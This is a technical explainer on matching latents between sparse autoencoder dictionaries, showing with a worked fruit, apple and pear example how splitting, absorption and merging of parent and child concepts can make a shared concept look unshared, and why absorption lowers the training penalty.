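# Matching parent and child concepts between sparse dictionaries that split or absorb them differently

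## Sparse dictionaries, parent and child concepts, and what counts as a match

A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions that researchers use to break a neural network's internal state into pieces that people can name. They usually obtain one by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network, on recorded states of the larger network. Two networks can then be compared by matching the entries in their dictionaries. If both dictionaries contain an entry that responds to French text, both networks presumably have a concept of French. An entry without a counterpart may represent a concept that only one of the networks has learned.

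That last step is unreliable because two dictionaries can divide the same material into different entries. One may have a single entry for fruit where the other has separate entries for apples, pears and other fruits. A search for the counterpart of "fruit" then finds no good match, even though both networks represent fruit.

### Activations and dictionaries

When a language model processes a word, each layer produces an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers take as input. Much interpretability research assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, and that each vector is roughly a sum of concept directions, scaled by how strongly each concept is present. Networks appear to represent more concepts than the vector has dimensions, which is called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review the theory of superposition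 in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. With more concepts than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so reading off one concept picks up a little of the others. This does limited harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

An SAE relies on that last condition. Its encoder turns the activation vector $a(x)$ for an input $x$ into a longer list of non-negative numbers $h_1(x), h_2(x), \dots$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then adds up fixed directions in those amounts:

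$$\hat a(x) = \sum_j h_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

Here $\hat a(x)$ is the reconstruction, $d_j$ is the decoder direction of unit $j$, and $b$ is the bias, a constant offset. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as the pair $(h_j, d_j)$, where $h_j$ is a rule for when the unit fires and $d_j$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Many papers call a latent a "feature" or "neuron", which makes it easy to confuse a unit of the dictionary with a concept in the model.

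Accurate reconstruction alone would not give readable latents, so training also pushes towards using few of them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, set the two standard recipes side by side. The first minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the number $\lambda$ sets the price of activity (an L1 penalty). Designers usually fix the length of every $d_j$ at one, since otherwise shrinking all the $h_j$ and lengthening the $d_j$ to compensate would lower the penalty for free. The other recipe, TopK, has no penalty: the encoder keeps the $k$ largest scores on each input and sets the rest to zero. A variant called BatchTopK applies the same budget to a whole batch of inputs, so that some inputs can use more latents than others. The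 number of latents that fire on an input is its L0, which papers usually give as an average.

Both recipes favour descriptions that use fewer latents for the same accuracy. Neither objective includes anything about concepts, which causes most of the difficulties described below.

### Parents, children and how dictionaries distort them

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) defines a hierarchy of concepts by implication. One concept is the parent of another if the parent is present whenever the child is. For example, "fruit" is the parent of "apple" because "apple" implies "fruit" but not the reverse.

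Suppose a model represents fruit with the direction $f$, apple with $u$ and pear with $v$. Its activation is $f + u$ on "apple", $f + v$ on "pear" and $f$ on "a bowl of fruit". A faithful dictionary has one latent for each of the three directions, and two of them fire on "apple". But a single latent with a decoder direction along $f + u$ would reconstruct "apple" just as well, and an objective that penalises active latents favours using one latent instead of two.

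Splitting happens when a dictionary makes this saving in every case. The concept "fruit" no longer has a latent of its own, and several narrower latents each fire on part of its cases. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of punctuation. Latents for commas, periods and question marks replace the general one, and the direction for "punctuation mark" remains only as a component of each of their decoder directions. In a dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L". They regard splits like this as fairly harmless, since both halves are easy to recognise.

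With absorption, the dictionary keeps a "fruit" latent that fires on pears and on bowls of fruit but not on apples, because the "apple" latent now carries $f$ as well as $u$. Chanin and colleagues documented a case in Gemma-2-2B. One latent looked like a good detector of words starting with "S" (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81), but it did not fire on "short", where a latent specific to "short" fired instead. Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the team removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, switching it off made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the missing parent direction had moved into the "short" latent, though it covers only one latent in one dictionary.

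Absorption can also be partial. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues observed in the benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) that the parent's latent often still fires weakly on the absorbed cases, with one or more other latents making up the difference. They therefore measure absorption as a fraction.

Merging has a different cause. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are concepts can't give each concept its own, and if some of those concepts tend to occur together, the error falls when one latent covers a blend of them. In the fruit example a single latent might fire on all fruit, with a decoder direction made of $f$ plus some of $u$ and some of $v$, slightly wrong on every input. Much of the literature calls this feature hedging. As Shi and colleagues explain, it comes from the reconstruction term and grows stronger as the dictionary gets narrower, although an L0 set too low also produces mixtures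 of correlated concepts. (Composition looks similar but isn't the same thing. Bussmann and colleagues use that word for a latent such as "red triangle", which fuses two independent concepts in order to save an active latent.)

The table shows which latents fire in each case. "Apple + fruit" stands for one latent whose direction contains both $f$ and $u$.

| Dictionary | On "apple" | On "pear" | On "a bowl of fruit" |
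|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | fruit; apple | fruit; pear | fruit |
| Split | apple + fruit | pear + fruit | other fruit |
| Apple absorbed | apple + fruit | fruit; pear | fruit |
| Merged | one blend | the same blend | the same blend |

Splitting and absorption are closer than their names suggest. If "pear" absorbs its share of the parent too, the old "fruit" latent fires only on what is left over, and the absorbed row of the table turns into the split row. More generally, Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, describes absorption as splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". The distinction is still useful to a researcher because absorption leaves a convincing "fruit" latent that misses cases, whereas splitting leaves no single latent that anyone would label "fruit".

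Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" to mean nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues mean by it. In Chanin and colleagues' sense, the parent's latent loses cases to a child. In the *HiPACE* sense, a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction, so the optimal dictionary contains a "fruit" latent but none for apple, banana or pear. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work uses the term differently. A finding that some setting "increases absorption" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which sense is meant. Below, absorption always has Chanin and colleagues' meaning.

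### Rules for matching latents

To compare two dictionaries, a researcher needs a score for how alike two latents are and a rule that turns scores into pairs. A latent has two halves, so there are two obvious scores. Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between the decoder directions, which for directions of length one is simply

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = \langle d_j, d_k \rangle$$

Activation similarity compares when the latents fire, over a common set of inputs:

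$$s_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\, h_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_x h_k(x)^2}}$$

Each sum is over all inputs $x$ in that set. Since latents never take negative values, this score ranges from 0 (the two never fire together) to 1 (they fire in fixed proportion). Subtracting each latent's mean first gives the ordinary correlation coefficient, which some researchers prefer.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, and vice versa, even when both dictionaries reconstruct their inputs exactly. The first case can arise from splitting. If two dictionaries both divide a concept into pieces that share one decoder direction, then a piece from one dictionary and a different piece from the other point the same way but never fire together. The reverse can happen when two concepts always occur together in fixed proportion,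 because their latents always fire together but their directions can be at right angles.

The simplest pairing rule is nearest neighbour, which pairs each latent with the latent in the other dictionary that scores highest with it. Averaging these highest scores across the dictionary gives the mean maximum cosine similarity. Several latents can have the same nearest neighbour. If one dictionary has a single "fruit" latent and the other splits that concept into several latents, every fragment may have "fruit" as its nearest neighbour, while "fruit" itself has only one.

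One-to-one matching rules out such sharing because each latent can have at most one partner. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose applied it to SAEs trained on the same data in the same order from different random starting points, using the cosine similarities of both encoder and decoder vectors. The distribution of matched similarities had two peaks, and Paulo and Belrose called the latents around the higher peak "shared" and those around the lower peak "orphans".

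Paulo and Belrose also checked whether the choice of rule mattered, and in their comparison it hardly did. Most latents had the same score under both rules, and the fraction counted as shared was essentially unchanged. This is reassuring for two runs of the same recipe, but less informative when one dictionary splits a concept that the other keeps whole. Several latents then have the same best match, and a one-to-one rule must give all but one of them a worse match. Rules that allow a latent several partners, through optimal transport or by grouping latents into coalitions, relax that constraint but have their own risks.

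Whichever rule pairs the latents, a threshold usually determines which pairs count as matches. *FaithfulSAE* (2025), for example, calls a latent "shared" if its cosine with its Hungarian partner reaches the threshold and an "orphan" if it does not, and uses the proportion of shared latents as a main measure of the dictionary. A common threshold is 0.7. Shi and colleagues describe a control experiment in which Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from independent seeds and found that 94% of the latents in the first had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with some latent in the second.

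The threshold matters a good deal, because a one-to-one assignment between dictionaries of equal size gives every latent a partner, however poor. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors can pick the same partner for a latent even when the cosines are only moderate. Agreement between the two methods therefore doesn't show that the match is good. A cutoff of 0.7 also makes a latent at 0.69 an orphan, although it doesn't differ in kind from one at 0.71.

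### Comparing two different models

The cosine between two decoder vectors is meaningful only if both are in the same space, and no choice of threshold changes this. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore compare only SAEs trained at the same location of the same model. If one model has activation vectors of 768 numbers and another has vectors of 1,024, the inner product isn't defined. Even if the lengths are equal, the cosine is close to meaningless, because the tenth coordinate in one separately trained network has no particular relation to the tenth coordinate in another. A researcher could first fit a map from one space to the other, but the scores would then depend on the quality of the map.

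Activation similarity still works when the latents come from different models. It requires only running both models on the same text and, if they tokenize it differently, aligning the token positions. A "French" latent in one model and a "French" latent in another will fire on the same passages, whatever their coordinates. Crosscoders avoid the pairing step by learning one joint dictionary for both models.

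Absorption damages the score based on firing patterns, which is the one that can still be used across models. In a small synthetic test by Chanin and colleagues, the parent's latent kept an essentially perfect decoder direction, and absorption affected only when it fired. Comparing decoder directions could still identify such a latent, but comparing firing patterns misses every input on which the child has taken over. Within one model, a researcher can check whether the two scores disagree, but doing so across models requires a map between the spaces.

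### When "unshared" is a false report

A latent can go unmatched for several reasons. The other model may lack the concept. The concept may be missing only from that model's dictionary, because the dictionary has too few latents or was trained too little. Or the dictionary may contain the concept in another form, with the parent split over several latents, partly absorbed by a child, or merged with something else. A concept is falsely unshared when both models represent it but a matching method assigns it to only one of them. The interesting cases for hierarchies are those where both dictionaries contain the concept but divide it differently.

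Dorrell raises the same worry about SAEs in general, that an SAE's strange behavior may come from the network or from a distortion the SAE introduced. He argues that splitting is probably weak evidence about whether networks encode hierarchies, since dictionary learning tends to break hierarchies up regardless. If he is right, an unmatched "fruit" latent is weak evidence that two models differ, and how weak depends on how often dictionaries of the same underlying concepts differ in this way.

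We can't measure that frequency in real language models, because nobody has a list of the concepts they contain. A researcher who finds "fruit" in only one of two dictionaries can check the result only against more dictionaries, or against probes that rely on their own assumptions. With planted concepts, the experimenter chooses the directions and decides how often each concept occurs and which concepts imply which others. The experimenter then generates activation vectors by adding up the directions that are present, trains dictionaries on those vectors, and can compare every latent with the known directions. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses planted concepts in this way, running a one-to-one matching between two SAEs and also between each SAE and the matrix of true directions. A matching method is wrong to label a concept unshared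 if that concept was planted in both sets of activations.

When an experimenter writes concept directions straight into the activation vectors, any distortion comes from the dictionary or the matching. An experimenter who instead plants concepts in the inputs of a small network, and lets the network form its own activations, has less control. Shi and colleagues point out that the network can itself merge correlated concepts, in which case a dictionary with a merged latent describes the network correctly but disagrees with the experimenter's list. The experimenter therefore has to specify what the dictionary was supposed to recover before calling a merged latent an error.

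## One parent and two children in three dictionaries: the match scores worked out

A parent concept and its two children are enough to make a shared concept look unshared. The example below is invented, and its scores follow from the two similarity formulas above, not from measurements of a trained network.

### The three dictionaries

Let fruit be the parent, P, with apple and pear as its children, C1 and C2. Their directions are still $f$, $u$ and $v$, which now have length one and are at right angles to each other. Each concept present in an input adds its direction at strength one. Of the inputs that involve fruit, 60% are apples, 20% are pears and 20% are bowls of fruit. Other inputs don't matter, because no latent in this family fires on them.

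Dictionary 1 is faithful and has a latent for each concept. Dictionary 2 shows absorption, as Chanin and colleagues define it, for apples. An apple's activation, $f + u$, has length $\sqrt 2$, so the apple latent has unit decoder direction $(f+u)/\sqrt 2$ and fires at strength $\sqrt 2$. Dictionary 3 also absorbs pears in the same way, so its fruit latent fires only on bowls.

| Dictionary | Fruit latent | Apple latent | Pear latent | Mean L0 |
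|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, faithful | $f$, on all fruit | $u$, on apples | $v$, on pears | 1.8 |
| 2, apple absorbed | $f$, on pears and bowls | $(f+u)/\sqrt 2$, on apples | $v$, on pears | 1.2 |
| 3, both absorbed | $f$, on bowls only | $(f+u)/\sqrt 2$, on apples | $(f+v)/\sqrt 2$, on pears | 1.0 |

The faithful dictionary needs two latents for every apple and pear and one for every bowl, so its average L0 is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$. All three dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so they have the same reconstruction error, and a training objective that rewards low L0 favours the absorbed versions.

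### The scores between the faithful and the apple-absorbed dictionary

Every latent here fires at one fixed strength whenever it fires at all. The strengths cancel out of the activation similarity, which leaves only the overlap between the two sets of inputs:

$$s_{\text{act}} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{\sqrt{|S|\,|T|}}$$

$S$ and $T$ are the sets of inputs on which the two latents fire, with their sizes given as shares of all fruit inputs. The faithful fruit latent fires on all fruit inputs and its counterpart in dictionary 2 fires on 40% of them, so their score is $0.4/\sqrt{1 \times 0.4} = \sqrt{0.4} = 0.63$. The table gives each pair's activation similarity, then its decoder cosine.

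| Faithful dictionary | Fruit latent of dictionary 2 | Apple latent of dictionary 2 | Pear latent of dictionary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0.63; 1.00 | 0.77; 0.71 | 0.45; 0.00 |
| Apple | 0.00; 0.00 | 1.00; 0.71 | 0.00; 0.00 |
| Pear | 0.71; 0.00 | 0.00; 0.00 | 1.00; 1.00 |

The faithful fruit latent has a higher co-firing score with the absorbing apple latent ($\sqrt{0.6} = 0.77$) than with the other dictionary's fruit latent. The pear latent and the reduced fruit latent score $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$, even though their directions are at right angles. They score this high because pears make up half of what the reduced fruit latent still covers.

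Some researchers subtract the means before comparing firing patterns. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), for instance, uses the Pearson correlation. Subtracting the means barely changes the score for a rare family. If 1% of all inputs involve fruit, the score between the two fruit latents is still 0.63, but if half of them do, it drops to 0.50.

### What the matching rules do with these scores

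One-to-one matching by activation pairs fruit with fruit, apple with apple and pear with pear, for a total similarity of 2.63. The next best assignment totals 2.15. At a cutoff of 0.7, the apple and pear pairs count as shared. The fruit pair is also correct but falls below the cutoff, so both fruit latents count as unshared, even though the two dictionaries describe exactly the same activations.

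Nearest neighbour gives a different answer. Starting from the faithful dictionary, it matches fruit to the absorbing apple latent with a score of 0.77, which is above the cutoff. Fruit is correctly counted as shared, but it is paired with a latent that any reader would label "apple". Starting from dictionary 2, the rule matches the reduced fruit latent to the faithful pear latent, which is also above the cutoff but wrong. The count of shared latents would look perfect, but a researcher who read the pairs would conclude that the two dictionaries confuse fruit with its varieties.

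Peng and colleagues also use a stricter rule, which they call exclusive matching. It keeps a pair only if neither latent has any other partner above the threshold. Applied to the activation scores above at 0.7, it keeps no pairs at all: fruit and apple compete for the same absorbing latent, and pear has two partners. (This is partly an accident of the cutoff. At 0.75 the competition over pear disappears and the pear latents match.)

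With decoder cosines, the two common rules agree. Both match each faithful latent to the partner with the same name, and all three pairs clear 0.7, though apple only just does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, let several latents share a nearest neighbour at a decoder cosine of 0.7. When they checked this against Hungarian matching, the sets of matched latents were nearly identical, with an intersection over union of 0.978. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports a similar finding. Both results rest on cosines between weight vectors, so neither shows that the choice of rule is harmless when only firing patterns can be compared.

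Absorbing the second child makes the parent harder to match. The fruit latents in the faithful dictionary and dictionary 3 score only $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.45$ by activation, though still 1.0 by decoder, and one-to-one matching rejects fruit by a wide margin. The nearest-neighbour result now depends on which dictionary the search starts from. It accepts fruit from the faithful dictionary, whose fruit latent scores 0.77 with dictionary 3's apple latent, but rejects it from dictionary 3, whose bowls-only latent scores at most 0.45 with any latent in the faithful dictionary.

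By contrast, all the latents in dictionaries 2 and 3 match at the 0.7 threshold by either score. The fruit latents score $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$ by activation and 1.0 by decoder, the apple latents are identical, and the pear latents score 1.0 by activation and 0.71 by decoder. Two distorted dictionaries can therefore match each other better than either matches the faithful one. This makes a high match rate poor evidence that a dictionary has recovered the planted concepts.

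### Decoder and activation scores fail on different latents

Absorption lowers the parent's activation score to 0.63 and leaves its decoder score at 1.0. The child latent still fires on all its cases, so its activation score stays at 1.0, but its direction tilts towards the parent, which lowers its decoder score to 0.71. Each score therefore detects the damage to only one of the two latents. Decoder cosines aren't available across two models, so a comparison between models can detect only the damage to the parent.

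Peng and colleagues report a real case with the same pattern. They trained dictionaries of many sizes on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns texts into vectors, and looked at latents for text beginning with "a". They used the directions from their largest dictionary, which had 131,072 latents, as stand-ins for the true ones. These stand-ins are themselves learned, so this isn't a comparison with known true directions. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents, the "a" latent had a weight of 0.92 on the stand-in "a" direction, but it fired on only 24% of the inputs beginning with "ab", 34% of those with "ap" and 39% of those with "as". Each of these three prefixes had its own latent, which also had a weight of about 0.35 on the "a" direction. Inputs beginning with "ah" had no such latent in that dictionary, and the "a" latent fired on all of them. A search by direction would find this "a"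 latent easily, but a search by firing pattern might not.

Combining the two scores helps in part. Accepting a pair when either score is high would recover the whole fruit family, but it would also match the reduced fruit latent with pear, a pair that scores 0.71 by activation and zero by decoder. Another option is to multiply the scores. Suvorikova and colleagues define a causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each latent's contribution is removed. If the rest of the model acts linearly, this similarity is the activation similarity times the cosine between the two directions after the model has transformed them. If the transformation also preserves angles, the faithful fruit latent scores 0.63 with the other fruit latent and 0.55 with the absorbing apple latent, while pear and fruit score zero with each other. The product ranks the partners correctly, but the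 fruit pair still scores below 0.7.

How far the child's direction tilts depends on the relative strengths of the two concepts, which the example set equal. If the parent is $c$ times as strong as the child, the absorbing latent points along

$$\frac{u + c f}{\sqrt{1 + c^2}}$$

and its cosine with the child's own direction is $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$. At $c = 1$ that is 0.707. At $c = 1.05$ it is 0.69, and the child fails the cutoff too. A weak parent causes the opposite problem, since the absorbing latent then looks almost like a pure child. The latent for "short" that Chanin and colleagues examined had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction of their probe, a classifier trained directly on the model's activations. On the word "short" it fired about five times as strongly as the main "S" latent, however, and so supplied a similar amount of the "S" direction. The strengths have no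 effect on the activation scores in the example, which depend only on how often the latents fire.

A tilted child direction doesn't prove absorption either. For any number $\lambda$,

$$h_f f + h_u u = (h_f + \lambda h_u)\, f + h_u\,(u - \lambda f)$$

where $h_f$ and $h_u$ are the strengths of fruit and apple. Peng and colleagues use this identity to show that the directions in a hierarchy aren't unique. With $\lambda = 1$, the fruit latent fires twice as strongly on apples and the apple direction leans away from fruit. Both latents still fire on exactly the right inputs, yet the apple latent's decoder cosine with its faithful counterpart is 0.71, the same as under full absorption. The sign of the tilt distinguishes the two cases: an absorbing latent leans towards the parent.

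Full absorption is the case $\lambda = -1$. Values between $-1$ and 0 give partial absorption, which lowers the match score surprisingly little. If the fruit latent keeps half its strength on apples, its match score by activation is 0.94. The score drops below 0.7 only after the latent loses about 93% of that strength. A dictionary can therefore have a substantial absorption score even when all its parent latents are still matched to their counterparts.

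### The square-root rule

The scores $\sqrt{0.4}$ and $\sqrt{0.6}$ are instances of a general rule. Suppose one dictionary represents a concept with a single latent that fires at strength $z(x)$, and a latent in the other dictionary fires at the same strength on some of those inputs and is silent on the rest. Call the mean of $z^2$ over all inputs the concept's energy, and let $s$ be the share of it that falls on the inputs where the second latent fires. As Suvorikova and colleagues derive for splitting, the activation similarity is then

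$$s_{\text{act}} = \frac{s\,E[z^2]}{\sqrt{E[z^2]}\,\sqrt{s\,E[z^2]}} = \sqrt{s}$$

If the concept always has the same strength, $s$ is the share of cases that the piece covers. A constant difference in scale, like the factor $\sqrt 2$ above, does not affect $s$.

The square root makes the measure more lenient than its scores suggest. A cutoff of 0.7 accepts any piece holding at least 49% of the concept, and a cutoff of 0.5 accepts any piece holding at least a quarter. A latent can score 0.9 and still miss 19% of the energy, so an audit that needs a latent to catch every case of something should not rely on such a score.

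If a parent splits into two equal halves, each half scores 0.71 and narrowly passes. If it splits into three equal thirds, each scores 0.58 and fails. Peng and colleagues give the example of pets that are all either dogs or cats. A dictionary with room for only two latents does best with one for "pet and dog" and one for "pet and cat", so it has no latent that fires on pets in general. If dogs and cats are equally common, a general "pet" latent in another dictionary narrowly matches either one. If there are also equally many rabbits, with their own latent, the general "pet" latent matches none of the three.

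By the same rule, if a single child absorbs a share $\varphi$ of the parent's energy, the parent's latent scores $\sqrt{1 - \varphi}$ with its reduced counterpart and $\sqrt{\varphi}$ with the absorbing latent. One-to-one activation matching at 0.7 therefore loses the parent once $\varphi$ exceeds 51%, and nearest neighbour switches to the child's latent once $\varphi$ exceeds 50%. Smaller losses don't change the count of shared latents. In the toy hierarchy of Chanin and colleagues, the parent occurred in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, so the child accounted for a fifth of the parent's cases. A parent latent that didn't fire on those cases would still score $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$ against one that fires whenever the parent occurs, well above the 0.7 threshold.

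Children therefore hide a parent only if they are common or there are many of them. Peng and colleagues' "a" latent may be an example. If the three prefixes on which it often failed were equally common and made up the whole family, it would keep an average of 32% of its cases and score about 0.57. The real family has more members and their frequencies differ, so this is only a rough indication.

### The ceiling when dictionaries differ in size

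One-to-one matching has another limit, which has nothing to do with similarity. If one dictionary has $m$ latents and the other has a larger number $n$, at most $m$ pairs are possible, and at least

$$1 - \frac{m}{n}$$

of the larger dictionary stays unmatched. With 4,000 and 16,000 latents that is 75%, however good the matches are and however low the threshold.

In the fruit family, a dictionary with room for only one latent minimises error by learning a blended direction, mostly $f$ with a good deal of $u$ and a little of $v$. This latent fires on all fruit. It scores 0.98 by activation and 0.81 by decoder with the faithful fruit latent, so the parent is matched in this case. The faithful apple and pear latents remain unmatched because the dictionary has no other latents to pair them with. Nearest-neighbour matching would also pair apple with the blend, at 0.89 by activation, because apples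 are so common.

The limit of one-to-one matching already affects real dictionaries of modest size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. With a decoder cosine of 0.7 as the cutoff, 657 latents in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in the smaller one, and the other 879 had one. A one-to-one rule can match at most 768 latents, so at least 111 of those 879 would count as unmatched despite having a close counterpart.

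Many of the 657 latents, however, do seem to represent something the smaller dictionary lacks. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have cosines of only about 0.3. Leask and colleagues added latents to the smaller dictionary one at a time. Latents below the cutoff tended to improve its reconstruction, while those above tended to make it worse by representing the same information twice. One-to-one matching counts both these new latents and the surplus pieces of old ones as unmatched.

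The simplest remedy is to state the result as a share of the smaller dictionary. For example, Peng and colleagues report that 72.6% of the directions in a Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents have a one-to-one match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. As a share of the largest dictionary, the same matches would come to 2.3%, when the highest possible share is 3.1%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the second would think the dictionaries had almost nothing in common. Changing the denominator doesn't help when the larger dictionary spreads a parent's cases over several latents, because no single latent covers enough of them.

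### Putting the parent back together

None of these dictionaries has lost any information about fruit. In dictionary 2 the missing cases are in the apple latent, and adding them back recovers the faithful fruit latent exactly:

$$h_{\text{fruit}}^{(1)} = h_{\text{fruit}}^{(2)} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\, h_{\text{apple}}^{(2)}$$

The superscripts indicate the dictionary. The similarity of the two sides is 1.0, compared with 0.63 and 0.77 for the two latents separately. Adding the two latents unweighted still gives 0.99, so the weights don't need to be exact. For dictionary 3, the sum must also include the pear latent, again with weight $1/\sqrt 2$.

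When several latents never fire together, the squares of their separate activation similarities with a concept add up to the share of the concept's energy that they can jointly reproduce. Here $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$, so the reduced fruit latent and the apple latent together can reproduce all of fruit's energy, although one of them fails the cutoff.

The apple latent in dictionary 2 is needed to match fruit, but it is also the only latent there that fires on apples, and the faithful apple latent equals $h_{\text{apple}}^{(2)}/\sqrt 2$. If a matching rule allows each latent in only one group and assigns this one to fruit, fruit matches perfectly but apple has no partner with a score above zero, so the false report of a missing concept now applies to apple rather than fruit. In dictionary 3, a complete fruit group would use all three latents and leave both children without a match. To recover every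 concept, a rule must count the absorbing latent towards both parent and child, either by reusing it or by dividing its weight between them, as a transport plan does.

Leask and colleagues also match whole groups of latents. They link latents across two dictionaries whenever their decoder cosine exceeds a threshold, then exchange each connected group as a unit. In the fruit example, a threshold of 0.7 links the faithful pair of fruit and apple to the fruit and apple latents of dictionary 2, and leaves pear in a separate group. Exchanging these groups leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so the grouping is correct, but it no longer identifies which latent is the parent. Raising the threshold to just 0.71 removes the links to the absorbing apple latent. The two fruit latents then look interchangeable, but swapping one for the other would remove the fruit direction from every apple's reconstruction.

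Links based on activation produce the wrong groups even at a threshold of 0.7. They group the faithful fruit and apple latents with only the absorbing apple latent, and the reduced fruit latent with pear. If a researcher replaced the faithful fruit and apple latents with the absorbing apple latent, a bowl of fruit would no longer activate anything. Leask and colleagues found that the two scores usually agree in practice, with one explaining 87% of the variance in the other for pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5. But that figure covers all such pairs, and a few absorbed parents would hardly change it.

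A rule that can only add latents together recovers every faithful latent exactly from dictionary 2, but it can't recover every dictionary 2 latent exactly from the faithful ones. The reduced fruit latent fires on fruit that isn't an apple, so it equals the faithful fruit latent minus the faithful apple latent. No sum with positive weights reproduces it, because the only faithful latent that fires on bowls also fires on apples. The best such sum mixes one part of the faithful fruit latent with three parts of the faithful pear latent and scores 0.79. That passes a cutoff of 0.7, but mostly because the mixture and the reduced fruit latent both fire on pears.

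## Theory: when splitting, absorbing or merging is the cheaper code

The three fruit dictionaries reconstruct every input equally well, so only the penalty on active latents determines which one training favors. Two training runs that differ in dictionary size, penalty or data may settle on different codes for the same hierarchy. Several theories predict which code has the lowest penalty under which conditions. Their predictions sometimes conflict, mostly because the theories assume different objectives and data.

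### How absorption lowers the loss

Under an L1 penalty, a dictionary pays $\lambda$ for each unit of latent strength. An apple has the activation $f + u$, so the faithful dictionary fires two latents at strength one and pays $2\lambda$. Now move a fraction $\delta$ of the fruit direction into the apple latent, whose direction becomes $u + \delta f$. The fruit latent has to supply only the rest:

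$$(1-\delta)\,f + (u + \delta f) = f + u$$

The reconstruction is the same, but the total strength has dropped from 2 to $2 - \delta$. For bowls of fruit, the total strength is still 1, because the apple latent is inactive on them.

Chanin and colleagues turn this into a proof. Their fruit latent reads the activation along $f - \delta u$ and sets negative results to zero, which gives $(f - \delta u)\cdot(f + u) = 1 - \delta$ on an apple and 1 on a bowl. An ordinary encoder can therefore compute the absorbed code. If $p_{11}$ is the share of inputs with both parent and child, and $p_{10}$ the share with the parent alone, the expected total strength is

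$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

The sparsity term falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, while the reconstruction error stays at zero. With a parent in 25% of inputs and a child in 5%, the term falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Full absorption therefore has the lowest total loss in this family of codes for any positive $\lambda$.

The proof assumes that concept directions are at right angles, that every concept has strength one whenever it is present, and that the child never occurs without the parent. It also assumes that the weights have the form just described. It ranks the codes within that form, but it doesn't show that training reaches the top-ranked one or that no dictionary outside that form would rank higher.

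One detail needs correcting for most SAEs. The direction $u + \delta f$ is longer than one, and SAEs usually fix decoder directions at length one. The apple latent must then fire at strength $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to compensate, so an apple costs

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

units. This still falls all the way to $\delta = 1$, but it ends at 1.41 instead of 1, so absorption saves 0.59 units per apple and not a full unit.

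An L1 penalty decreases with each small step towards absorption, but a penalty on the number of active latents (L0) decreases only when absorption is complete, because both latents fire on apples for every $\delta$ below 1.

### Why a faithful hierarchy isn't a stable optimum

Dorrell studies what every optimal dictionary must look like, without assuming any particular form for the weights. His idealised problem has the usual squared error and L1 penalty but no encoder, so the latent strengths can take whatever non-negative values minimise the loss for each input. He derives a condition on how latents relate to each other from the fact that no small change lowers the loss at a local optimum.

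For two latents the condition is fairly simple. Rescale the strength of latent $k$ by its mean over all inputs, $m_k$:

$$g_k(x) = \frac{h_k(x)}{m_k} - 1$$

This equals $-1$ when the latent is silent and grows as it fires more strongly. Now look only at inputs on which another latent $j$ is silent. The negative cosine $-\langle d_j, d_k\rangle$ must lie between the smallest and largest values that $g_k$ takes on those inputs. (The full condition covers all latents at once. It requires the vector of negative cosines to lie in the convex hull of the corresponding points, the smallest convex region that contains them.)

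Two unrelated rare concepts easily meet this condition. When "fruit" is absent, "French" can be absent or strongly present, so the allowed range is wide and their directions can form any angle. But "apple" is always absent when "fruit" is, so the range shrinks to the single value $-1$ and the cosine would have to be exactly 1. A parent and child with different directions therefore can't both have faithful latents at an optimum.

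The absorption argument helps explain why. For small $\delta$, $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ is about $1 + \delta^2/2$, so tilting the apple direction slightly towards fruit adds only about $\delta^2/2$ to the penalty, while the fruit latent's contribution falls by $\delta$ on every apple. If apples could occur without fruit, the same tilt would add some fruit to inputs that have none, and a fruit latent that can't go negative couldn't remove it.

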